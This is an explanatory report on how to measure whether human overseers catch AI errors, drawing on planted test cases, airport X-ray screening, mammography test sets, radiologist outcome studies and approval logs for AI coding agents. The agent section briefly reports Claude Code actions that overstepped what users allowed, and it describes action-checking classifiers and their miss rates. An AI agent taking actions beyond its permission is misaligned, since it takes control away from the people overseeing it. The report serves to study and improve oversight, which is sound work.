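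The best place for the line depends on how common the AI's errors are and how much harm each mistake does. A reviewer should override when the evidence is at least this many times as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right:

(share of verdicts that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (harm of a false override ÷ harm of a missed error)

If the AI is 99% accurate and a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, the best threshold for overriding is about 5. The reviewer's threshold is about 2.7, so she overrides a little too readily for that job.

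Sensitivity is hard to calculate from a small test, where a rate can easily be 0% or 100%, because *z* is infinite at those values. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. In this example, the correction would give the colleague who accepts everything a sensitivity of about 0.5, although she can't tell right verdicts from wrong ones at all. Peh and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

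The two relative reliance measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative reliance on AI is how often the reviewer switched to the AI's answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right, which she did on 8 of 12 claims (67%). Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong, which she did on 16 of 18 (89%). Both measures leave out the two errors that she and the AI made independently, which lower her catch rate but aren't deference.

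In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each person saw. Without explanations, relative reliance on AI was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative reliance on AI rose to 39% and relative self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69%. Participants apparently became better at accepting good advice without becoming much worse at rejecting bad advice. An agreement rate would have shown only that they followed the AI more often.

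*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides a person's shortfall from the best result she could have reached into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong cases. The reviewer and the AI initially disagreed on 30 claims. If she had picked the right side every time, she would have finished with 98 correct answers. The best she could have done by following one source throughout was 86, by keeping her own first answers. Combining the two sources could therefore add at most 12 correct answers, and both losses are measured as fractions of those 12.

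She sided with the AI on ten of the 30 disagreements. If she had chosen those ten perfectly, she would have got 96 answers right, two fewer than the best possible score of 98, because she followed the AI slightly too rarely. She got 92, so she lost another four by following it on the wrong claims. Her reliance loss is therefore 2/12 and her discrimination loss is 4/12. The target of 98 is optimistic, since the file may not contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious target by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

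The distinction can change what an employer does next. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped.

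Researchers haven't agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found 22 suitable experiments published since 2018. Ten counted wrong advice that people accepted and right advice that they rejected, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a different one. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. An employer therefore can't look up what a good score would be for a professional.

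The catch rate and false override rate are probably enough for decisions about lighter oversight, and they don't require a blind judgement. The other measures are more useful for deciding what to teach someone who scores badly. But all of these measures depend on there being a clear right answer. If the AI drafts a letter instead of giving a yes/no verdict, the employer has to decide beforehand which statement is the planted error and what counts as correcting it.

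### How many planted cases it takes

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so she might miss one error in 12 or more than two in five. If she caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Her false override rate of 4 in 80 has an interval of about 2% to 12%.

A perfect score proves little if the test is short. Peh and colleagues calculate how many times an AI must fail a task before a tester can conclude that it rarely passes, and the same calculation applies to an overseer who catches every error. If she catches five out of five, we can be 95% confident only that her catch rate is above about 55%. She would need to catch 29 out of 29 to show that it is above 90%.

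Small differences between people are even harder to establish. Even with 960 decisions on wrong advice, Mishra and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between catch rates of 40.0% and 37.7%. If a manager ranks ten reviewers on 20 planted errors each, the ranking will mostly reflect luck.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have planted test cases on a large scale for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she looks at the bag again without the false image. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) that a message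 also appears if she doesn't respond in time. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise them according to their scores.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is acceptable for a first impression, but when the score has consequences for the person, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

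| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 projected images in six months. By the last half-year, more than 80% of screeners had seen too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

Screeners' projection scores predicted how well they found real objects. The airport ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners caught the items 79% of the time. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger analysis is the best evidence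 that planted cases measure screeners' ability to find real objects.

But the airport recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%, although the delays would soon reveal what she was doing. In another paper, Hofer and Schwaninger recommend sensitivity measures for screeners instead of the hit rate alone. The study shows that planted cases can measure how well people find threats. But because the screeners searched the images without automated explosive detection, it didn't test whether such cases can measure how well people resist a machine's wrong advice.

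### Test sets for breast screening

British breast screening openly tests readers with cases whose answers are known. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in the PERFORMS scheme, which provides a set of 60 cases twice a year. The right answer is established by a pathology report or a normal follow-up after three years, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025). Across ten of these sets, 1,258 readers on average recalled 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and cleared 79.2% of those without.

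Cancers are so rare in ordinary work that an audit of everyday results can take several years to classify a reader, according to *Look how far we have come*. A set of 60 difficult cases containing many cancers takes far less time.

In *The Relationship between Mammography Readers’ Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, Chen and James (2020) compared the scores with actual screening results. Readers with unusually low PERFORMS scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for everyone else. Readers in the programme must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and at that workload a low scorer would find three or four fewer cancers a year. The test therefore identifies a group that does worse, but the gap is small enough that many low scorers may well be doing acceptable work.

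Overseers can also learn from cases whose answers are known. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe an optional case set in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*. The set concentrated on harmless features that tend to make readers recall patients unnecessarily. The recall rate fell among the 317 readers who also took the regular tests before and after it.

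### Known-answer questions for annotators

Companies that pay people to label images or text often mix in questions with known answers, and stop using annotators who get too many of them wrong. The method suits this work because each item takes seconds. If one question in 20 has a known answer, an annotator who labels 1,000 items in a day provides 50 test results, while a claims reviewer might need months to provide as many.

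The mix of questions matters, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared among the items that annotators labelled. Annotators missed the target more often when it was rarer. In one of the studies, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Collecting more judgements per item, which usually reduces errors, didn't reduce these misses, because most annotators made the same mistake. A company that screened annotators with a separate quiz in which half the items were targets could approve people who would then miss most targets when they are rare.

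### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The same thing happens when people search for objects in pictures. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

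Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in their normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. These results fit the usual explanation that people who rarely find anything demand more evidence before raising an alarm and stop looking sooner.

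A test in which the AI is wrong half the time will therefore probably overstate how many errors a reviewer catches in a job where it is wrong 1% of the time. The solution is to plant errors slowly. The hospital's planted cases raised the share of women with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. But this takes a long time. Each radiologist saw about eight planted cases in nine months, which was enough to measure the department's performance but far too few to measure one radiologist's.

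An employer in a hurry could plant many errors in a short time and adjust the catch rate downward, but nobody knows how large the adjustment should be for claims or code. Frequent planting may also keep reviewers alert, since having more errors to find should keep them looking. Airports project false threats partly for this reason. If frequent planting does have this effect, a reviewer who did well during the test will catch a smaller share of errors once the planting stops.

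### People who know they are being tested

Evans and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being in a study. They doubted that motivation explained the gap, since radiologists should try at least as hard for apparently real patients. But people who know they are being tested may look for problems more actively than they do in ordinary work. Scores from a scheduled test are therefore best treated as a measure of what a reviewer can do when she is paying attention.

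Planting cases all year, without saying which ones they are, largely solves this. The airport's screeners knew about the false images but not which bag would have one. Keeping the whole programme secret would be difficult and would damage trust when it came out. But reviewers who know about the programme may expect traps and start to override correct verdicts, so the employer should watch the false override rate on ordinary claims after the planting begins.

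### Cases that give themselves away

Reviewers who can recognise a planted case can check that one carefully and rush the rest. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) reported in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at an international airport thought about a third of the projected images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. Reviewers might recognise a planted claims file by an old form, a date that doesn't fit or a hospital that has since closed.

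Repetition causes the same problem. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each type of machine had a library of about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Over the four years, average scores rose and screeners' scores became more alike, so a reliable score required roughly twice as many images. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned the images, and the researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, and checking the images for visible flaws.

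An insurer therefore needs a steady supply of new cases and someone to prepare them. It can easily check whether the planted claims are recognizable by asking a few reviewers to pick them out of a mixed pile. If the reviewers do better than chance, the planted claims need to look more like real ones.

A reviewer could also get help from a second AI. In Peh and colleagues' trials, a current commercial model given a faulty draft and its source corrected every error in all 15 runs. A reviewer who pasted each file into such a model would catch most errors of that kind without reading much herself. This may not matter if she does the same with ordinary claims and the second model catches real errors just as well. But errors that software inserts into a good draft may be easier for a model to spot than those that models make, in which case the test would overstate how well she catches real errors.

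### Planted errors and the AI's real ones

An employer can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. If the planted errors all come from successful appeals, they are ones that a patient noticed and had the energy to fight. Reviewers could become very good at catching those and still miss a kind that nobody has reported. The employer can remedy this by adding errors found in random audits, but these audits are expensive because somebody has to establish the right answer in cases that nobody has questioned.

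The AI's errors also change. Peh and colleagues found that small changes to a task could greatly change a model's mistakes. After they added six facts that made no difference to a human candidate, the rate of one fault fell from nine runs in ten to four in ten. They recommend testing every task again whenever the model changes. All of their evidence comes from one model and simulated candidates, and they work for an institute that is developing the test commercially. But their advice is sensible for planted cases too, because a set built from last year's errors may contain mistakes that the current version no longer makes.

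### A rule for lighter oversight

Suppose the insurer's AI is right on 99% of claims, and the insurer judges that a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false override. Each reviewer handles 200 ordinary claims a week, and a colleague normally checks a random 20% of them. The insurer adds nine planted claims a week, three with wrong verdicts and six with right ones, which takes about 4% of a reviewer's time. After 34 weeks she has decided 102 planted errors and 204 planted correct verdicts. The insurer could then reduce the checks on her work if she meets these conditions:

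1. The lower end of the 95% interval for her catch rate is at least 70%.
2. The upper end of the interval for her false override rate is below the level at which her overrides would do more harm than good.
3. Random checks continue on 5% of her claims, whether or not she agreed with the AI.
4. The arrangement expires after a year, or as soon as the AI or the type of claim changes.

An insurer could choose a threshold other than 70%. With this AI, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors lets through three in every 1,000 claims, so an insurer that could tolerate only one would have to require 90%. Using the lower end of the interval prevents people from qualifying through a short run of luck. To pass, a reviewer must catch 79 of 100 planted errors, or 19 of 20 if the insurer plants only 20. With 100 planted errors, the chance of passing is about 3% for someone who truly catches 70% of errors and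 about 97% for someone who catches 85%. A reviewer with a true rate of 80% would fail about a third of the time, which she might reasonably consider unfair, but planting more errors would make this less likely.

The ceiling on false overrides follows from the break-even condition, with the harm of each mistake included:

ceiling = catch rate × (share of verdicts that are wrong ÷ share that are right) × (harm of a missed error ÷ harm of a false override)

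With a catch rate of 70%, this gives a ceiling of 0.70 × (1 ÷ 99) × 20, or about 14%. The reviewer who wrongly changed 4 of 80 correct verdicts passes, because the upper end of her interval is about 12%. If the AI improved to 99.5%, the ceiling would fall to about 7% and she would fail, though more planted cases might show that her true rate is low enough. The planted correct verdicts should mostly be ordinary ones here, since a set full of surprising cases would make her false override rate look higher than it is.

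The random checks won't reveal much about her. Five per cent of her work is ten claims a week, or about 520 a year. If she catches 80% of the AI's errors, those 520 claims will contain about one that she missed. But across 100 reviewers, the same checks would find about 100 missed errors a year. That is enough to show whether the AI is getting worse and whether its real mistakes still resemble the planted ones, and the checks also supply new cases to plant.

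The insurer keeps planting errors after she qualifies, so it has fresh results when the year ends. It can also set a threshold for resuming full checks immediately, for example if she catches fewer than 30 of her last 50 planted errors. Someone who still catches 80% would almost never score that low by chance.

Expiry is the hardest condition to meet, because an insurer that updates its AI every six months would need a new set of errors each time, and no reviewer would finish the 34 weeks of testing before the next update. The insurer could plant claims faster, but that might inflate the catch rate. It could also keep a reviewer's old result if she does well on a small set of the new version's errors, but a set of 20 would reveal only a large drop in her catch rate. Otherwise, it would have to keep full checks on every reviewer until it updated the AI less often.

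## Judging overseers by outcomes and independent readings

An insurer that can't keep its planted claims up to date can still learn from ordinary work if it can find out which decisions were right. It can wait to see what happens afterwards, or it can have each case judged afresh by people who have seen neither the AI's answer nor the overseer's.

### Radiologists and missed pneumonia

The best example of scoring people by outcomes is a study of radiologists that doesn't involve AI. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) examined 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, which is the share of patients she diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, which is the share who left without that diagnosis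 and came back with pneumonia within ten days.

Unnecessary diagnoses don't show up in the records, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether he had pneumonia. This is the selective labels problem from the bail courts. Radiologists may also differ in both skill and willingness to diagnose. A cautious radiologist diagnoses more of the borderline patients, so she should miss fewer cases than an equally skilled but less cautious colleague.

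The researchers could separate skill from caution because, as with the bail judges, chance largely decides who gets which case, so each radiologist sees about the same share of patients with pneumonia. Suppose that radiologists A and B each read 1,000 X-rays. A diagnoses 120 patients and misses 15, while B diagnoses 90 and misses 5. If 50 patients in each group really have pneumonia, A was right about 35 of her 120 and B about 45 of her 90, so A made 85 unnecessary diagnoses and B made 45. The 50 is invented, but A has 40 more unnecessary diagnoses whatever the true number is, because

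unnecessary diagnoses = diagnoses + misses − patients who have pneumonia

and the last term is the same for both. A radiologist is therefore less skilled than a colleague if she misses more patients and also has a higher total of diagnoses plus misses. If she misses fewer but has a higher total, she may simply be more cautious, and the rule can't rank the two.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 8.9% and 12.3% for diagnosis rates, and 0.2% and 1.8% for miss rates. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points.

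Chan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how closely each radiologist's impressions of X-rays correlated with patients' true conditions. The correlation was 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more often also missed more cases comes directly from the data. More skilled radiologists tended to be older or to read more chest X-rays. They also spent longer writing shorter reports, so effort may be part of skill.

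The study also shows how a uniform rule can do harm. Radiologists behaved as if missing a case of pneumonia was about 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Given that weighting, a radiologist who often can't tell who is ill should diagnose more people. If a hospital made every radiologist diagnose the same share of patients, the weaker ones would have to send home people they had good reason to worry about. In the model, such a rule could leave patients worse off overall, while better training could help them a great deal. An agreement target has the same weakness, because a reviewer's best override rate depends on her skill.

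### The same method with an AI in the room

A hospital could use this approach on radiologists who oversee an AI. Suppose it randomly assigns each of two radiologists 1,000 scans that the AI has cleared. Both override the AI on 30 scans, so both agree with it 97% of the time. Eight of the patients whose scans the first radiologist accepted later turn out to have disease, compared with three of the second's. Each radiologist started with about the same number of AI errors, so the first caught about five fewer errors and made about five more false overrides.

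The hospital can rank the radiologists without knowing how many errors the AI made, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be luck. Some later illnesses won't be the radiologist's fault because they began after the scan, but random assignment should spread these cases about evenly.

### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

Few people appeal in claims work, but an insurer can use a random audit to find the right answers that appeals would have revealed. It randomly selects accepted verdicts and pays someone to establish the right answer for each, by rereading the file or by getting new evidence, for example by calling the nursing home. Because the insurer knows each claim's chance of selection, it can use the sample to estimate results for all accepted verdicts.

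Suppose a reviewer at an insurer decides 10,000 claims, accepting the AI's verdict on 9,500 and changing 500. The insurer audits one in 20 of the accepted verdicts, or 475, and finds two errors, which suggests that she missed about 40 in all. It also audits 100 of her overrides and finds that 80 were right, which suggests that she caught about 400 errors. Her estimated catch rate is 400 out of 440, or 91%. But the estimate of missed errors is based on only two found in the audit. Allowing for chance in that figure alone, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%.

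Auditing is slow because most cases contain no AI error. On average, the number of audits needed to find ten errors is ten divided by the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Random audits to find ten errors | Time at 15 minutes per audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

To be 95% sure of finding ten errors, the insurer would need over 50% more audits. Ten errors are also too few to measure one reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she caught eight of them, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. When the AI's error rate is 0.1%, auditing a single reviewer this thoroughly would take more than a year of somebody's working time, so random audits of such an AI are useful only for judging a whole department.

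The insurer can find more errors per audit by picking more of the claims that look doubtful, such as those where a second AI disagrees with the first. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it samples at random from both the doubtful and the safe-looking claims and scales up each group's results separately. If it left out the safe-looking claims, it would miss the AI's confident errors.

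An audit can't recover every missing outcome, such as whether the detained defendants that Angelova and colleagues studied would have come back to court.

### Readers who start from scratch

A blind re-review gives the case to someone who doesn't know what the AI or the overseer decided. Some European breast-screening programmes already work like this. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers, who couldn't see the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer. The second readings revealed those 82 misses without anyone waiting for symptoms, but they also brought back 530 women without cancer for tests.

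As those 530 recalls suggest, a fresh reader who disagrees may be the one who is wrong. Suppose an auditor rereads 1,000 accepted claims, ten of them wrongly accepted, and is right 95% of the time. She will object to nine or ten of the wrong verdicts and about 50 of the 990 right ones. If the insurer treated her readings as ground truth, about five out of six of the errors it attributed to the reviewer would actually be correct decisions.

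The remedy is to have at least one more person adjudicate the disagreement. If another blind reader with the same accuracy decides the disputed claims, about nine real errors remain and only two or three imaginary ones. This assumes that the two auditors' mistakes are unrelated.

It may be better if the adjudicator doesn't know there is a dispute. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 studies. One of them, a 1978 experiment, had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays and compared several ways of combining their readings. The most effective was to have a third reader who didn't know about the disagreement cast the deciding vote, which cut errors by 37%. An insurer could do this by mixing disputed claims with undisputed ones before sending them to the adjudicator.

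Specialists make better adjudicators than generalists, but they still make mistakes. In two of the studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, subspecialists reread scans that other radiologists had reported. Where a final diagnosis was available, the subspecialist's reading was more accurate in 84% of cases in one study and 90% in the other.

### RADPEER and the visible first report

Most peer review of American radiologists has worked differently. Radiologists often look at a patient's earlier images when reading new ones. In RADPEER, a scheme run by the American College of Radiology, the radiologist also reads the earlier report and scores it 1 if she agrees, or 2 to 4 for increasingly serious disagreement. This adds little work because she is already looking at the old images. But she knows her colleague's answer before she gives her own, just as an overseer knows the AI's.

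Recorded disagreement is very low. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) used RADPEER scores in a Canadian radiology practice, with software that chose the cases at random. Davis worked for the company that sells the software. Reviewers agreed with the earlier report in 99.1% of 1,705 reviews and recorded a clinically significant disagreement in ten. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program*, a later study of 29,044 reviews, reported a significant disagreement rate of 0.42%.

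By contrast, blinded research studies have found disagreement rates of 30% or more, according to O'Keeffe and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because research studies include more patients with something wrong, and most disagreements are about findings that one reader missed. But the paper also cites a suggestion that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues. In another hospital's scheme, some reviewers gave a report a score of 1 while criticising it in their written comments.

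The way a peer review is run can greatly change how many disagreements it finds. Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019), in *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, studied a hospital where radiologists entered RADPEER scores on a website. Three departments switched to a tool that picked cases at random, showed them in the usual image viewer and removed the original radiologist's name. Over the next four months, their average rate of significant disagreements rose from 0.19% to 0.93%. Three departments that kept the old method recorded no significant disagreements before or after. The tool changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from hiding the name. Reviewers could still read the earlier report, and a fully blind review might have found more disagreements.

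Screening data show more clearly how seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England, where some centres hid the first decision and others didn't. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, the second reader recalled 2.3% of women either way.

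This second result doesn't fit well with the idea that a visible report stops reviewers from noticing misses. Radiologists may notice the misses but be more reluctant to record a colleague's error than to recall a patient. The centres also differed in other ways. First readers had no earlier decision to see, yet they recalled fewer women at the centres that hid decisions.

Who wrote the first report seems to matter too. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 Scottish examinations in which second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced than they were. An insurer that gave a junior auditor its top reviewer's files, with the reviewer's name and decisions attached, should expect few objections.

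Agreeing is even easier for a supervisor who sees both the AI's verdict and the reviewer's acceptance of it. It takes no effort and offends nobody, while objecting means contradicting both a colleague and the AI. If the insurer then cites the low rate of objections as proof that its reviewers are competent, it has measured agreement again, this time between the supervisor and the reviewer.

### Choosing between the two

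| | Later outcomes | Blind rereading of a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Ten days for missed pneumonia, years for some cancers | Days or weeks |
| Cost | Low if existing records show what happened | Expert time on every case, more on disputed ones |
| Coverage | Only cases where the decision lets the outcome show | Any case whose file contains enough evidence |
| Noise for one overseer | High if serious errors are rare | High unless the sample is large |
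| Errors shared with the AI | Few | Possibly many |

The main weakness of expert panels is that they can share the AI's errors. The panel usually reads the same file or image as the AI, and the AI may have learned from the judgements of similar experts. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and the panel makes 30 of the same ones. An overseer who corrects all 100 will be credited with 70 catches and 30 false overrides. An overseer who approves everything will appear to have let through only 70 errors. The panel therefore understates the difference between the two overseers. Later outcomes mostly avoid this problem, because whether a patient comes back with pneumonia doesn't depend on how anyone read the X-ray.

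Judging overseers by outcomes works best where the truth emerges soon and regardless of what the overseer decides, as with a forecast of next month's sales. It works less well for loans, since an applicant who is refused never gets the chance to repay. Blind rereading suits claims, document checks and X-ray findings that have no definitive test, provided the file contains what a careful person needs to know. Breast screening can use both methods, with a blinded second reading now and the cancers found after screening as a later check on both readers.

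Either source is too expensive for some employers. O'Keeffe and colleagues describe tracking every radiology patient to a final diagnosis as prohibitively expensive. Peer review is also expensive, because the rates of significant disagreement they cite, 0.2% to 0.8%, mean one disagreement for every 125 to 500 reviews. The paper gives a range of 125 to 200, which doesn't fit the lower rate. Reviewers in their study also left 24% of the assigned cases undone, and one left 74%. If reviewers skip the difficult cases, the audited sample is no longer random.

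Sometimes neither outcomes nor independent readings can supply a right answer, because people disagree about what it is. No later outcome shows what mark an essay deserved. A panel can vote on whether a borderline patient needs another week in a nursing home, but the vote may depend on who is on the panel. Even in radiology, when several subspecialists reviewed 25 cases with clinically significant disagreements, they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (kappas of 0.11 to 0.20).

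Scoring an overseer against a bare majority of such a panel mostly measures whether she thinks like its members. An employer could score her only on cases where the panel is nearly unanimous, but these tend to be easy, so the score will overstate her catch rate on the rest. For disputed cases, the employer can check that she read the file, applied the organisation's rules and gave reasons that fit the evidence. A reviewer can do all of that and still disagree with the AI or with an equally careful colleague.

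## People who oversee AI agents and rate model output

Two newer jobs produce huge amounts of data on how often people agree with an AI. In one, people approve the actions of an AI agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks, such as changing a program, running it and fixing what breaks. In the other, people rate a language model's answers so that its developer can use the ratings in training. The software logs every click in both jobs, but checking whether a click was right can take an expert far longer than the click did.

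### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

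A high approval rate may mean that the agent is reliable, that users are skilled and refuse the few bad requests, or that they are tired and approve requests without reading them. The rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous request and a user who catches none will have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart, provided they treat the harmless requests alike. A user with a 97% approval rate rejects 30 of the 1,000 requests, and at least 29 of those are harmless requests that she didn't want for some other reason.

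Anthropic thinks that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex. The 39% figure gives this some support, since users evidently push back on some questions. But reasonable people can disagree about the choices in a plan, and a user who rejects a plan may only be asking for a revision.

An experiment with planted cases provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

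The decline fits the tired-user explanation. However, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment measures how well the group did but can't identify which testers are good at the job.

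Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a classifier that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only six of the 116 it missed (5%), where human review would have been most useful.

### What experienced users do

Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

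Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but the figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, so part of the rise would occur even if people were no more attentive. People who reach 750 sessions also presumably liked the product enough to keep using it.

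An employer can't calculate a useful approval rate for a developer who has switched approvals off, because she may be watching every step or not watching at all. Standing permissions also distort the figure. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its programming agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. A developer who does this only for harmless commands removes many easy approvals from her record, so her recorded approval rate falls even though she treats every command as she did before.

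### Developers hand approval to another AI

To ask users for approval less often, Anthropic began making the automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent normally works.

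Human approvals are also a poor standard for testing the reviewer. OpenAI compared its reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. If users approve by reflex, agreement with them shows only that the reviewer rarely obstructs users. OpenAI therefore treats agreement as a measure of usability, and it tests safety on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

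Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, and an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of them. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. Any that an employee approved and nobody noticed are missing from the set, which is the selective labels problem again. The classifier would probably miss a larger share of those, since in the experiment with testers it missed 12% of the dangerous commands that people approved and 4% of those that people caught.

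### When approval is only a formality

A person may approve an agent's work without checking it because checking isn't practical. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that an overseer must know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to direct it, and be able to step in soon enough. They found that developers tend to concentrate on the last of these four requirements, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

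In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Someone who approves an answer like this without reading the log may be careless, or may have 20 more answers to review that day.

Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a better AI can lead even a fully rational worker to delegate more and become less valuable to her employer. A high approval rate could therefore mean both that the agent is reliable and that the user has stopped checking. Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in one computational biology laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often.

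When the agent has finished, developers also decide whether to merge its proposed change into the main program. Amplifying, which tracks public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates that people merged 87.5% of Codex's proposed changes in the summer of 2026. Only 2.9% of the merged changes had a review on record. Many developers may have read the code on their own computers before merging it, but an employer can't treat the merge rate as a record of careful reviews.

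### Fact-checkers at Google DeepMind

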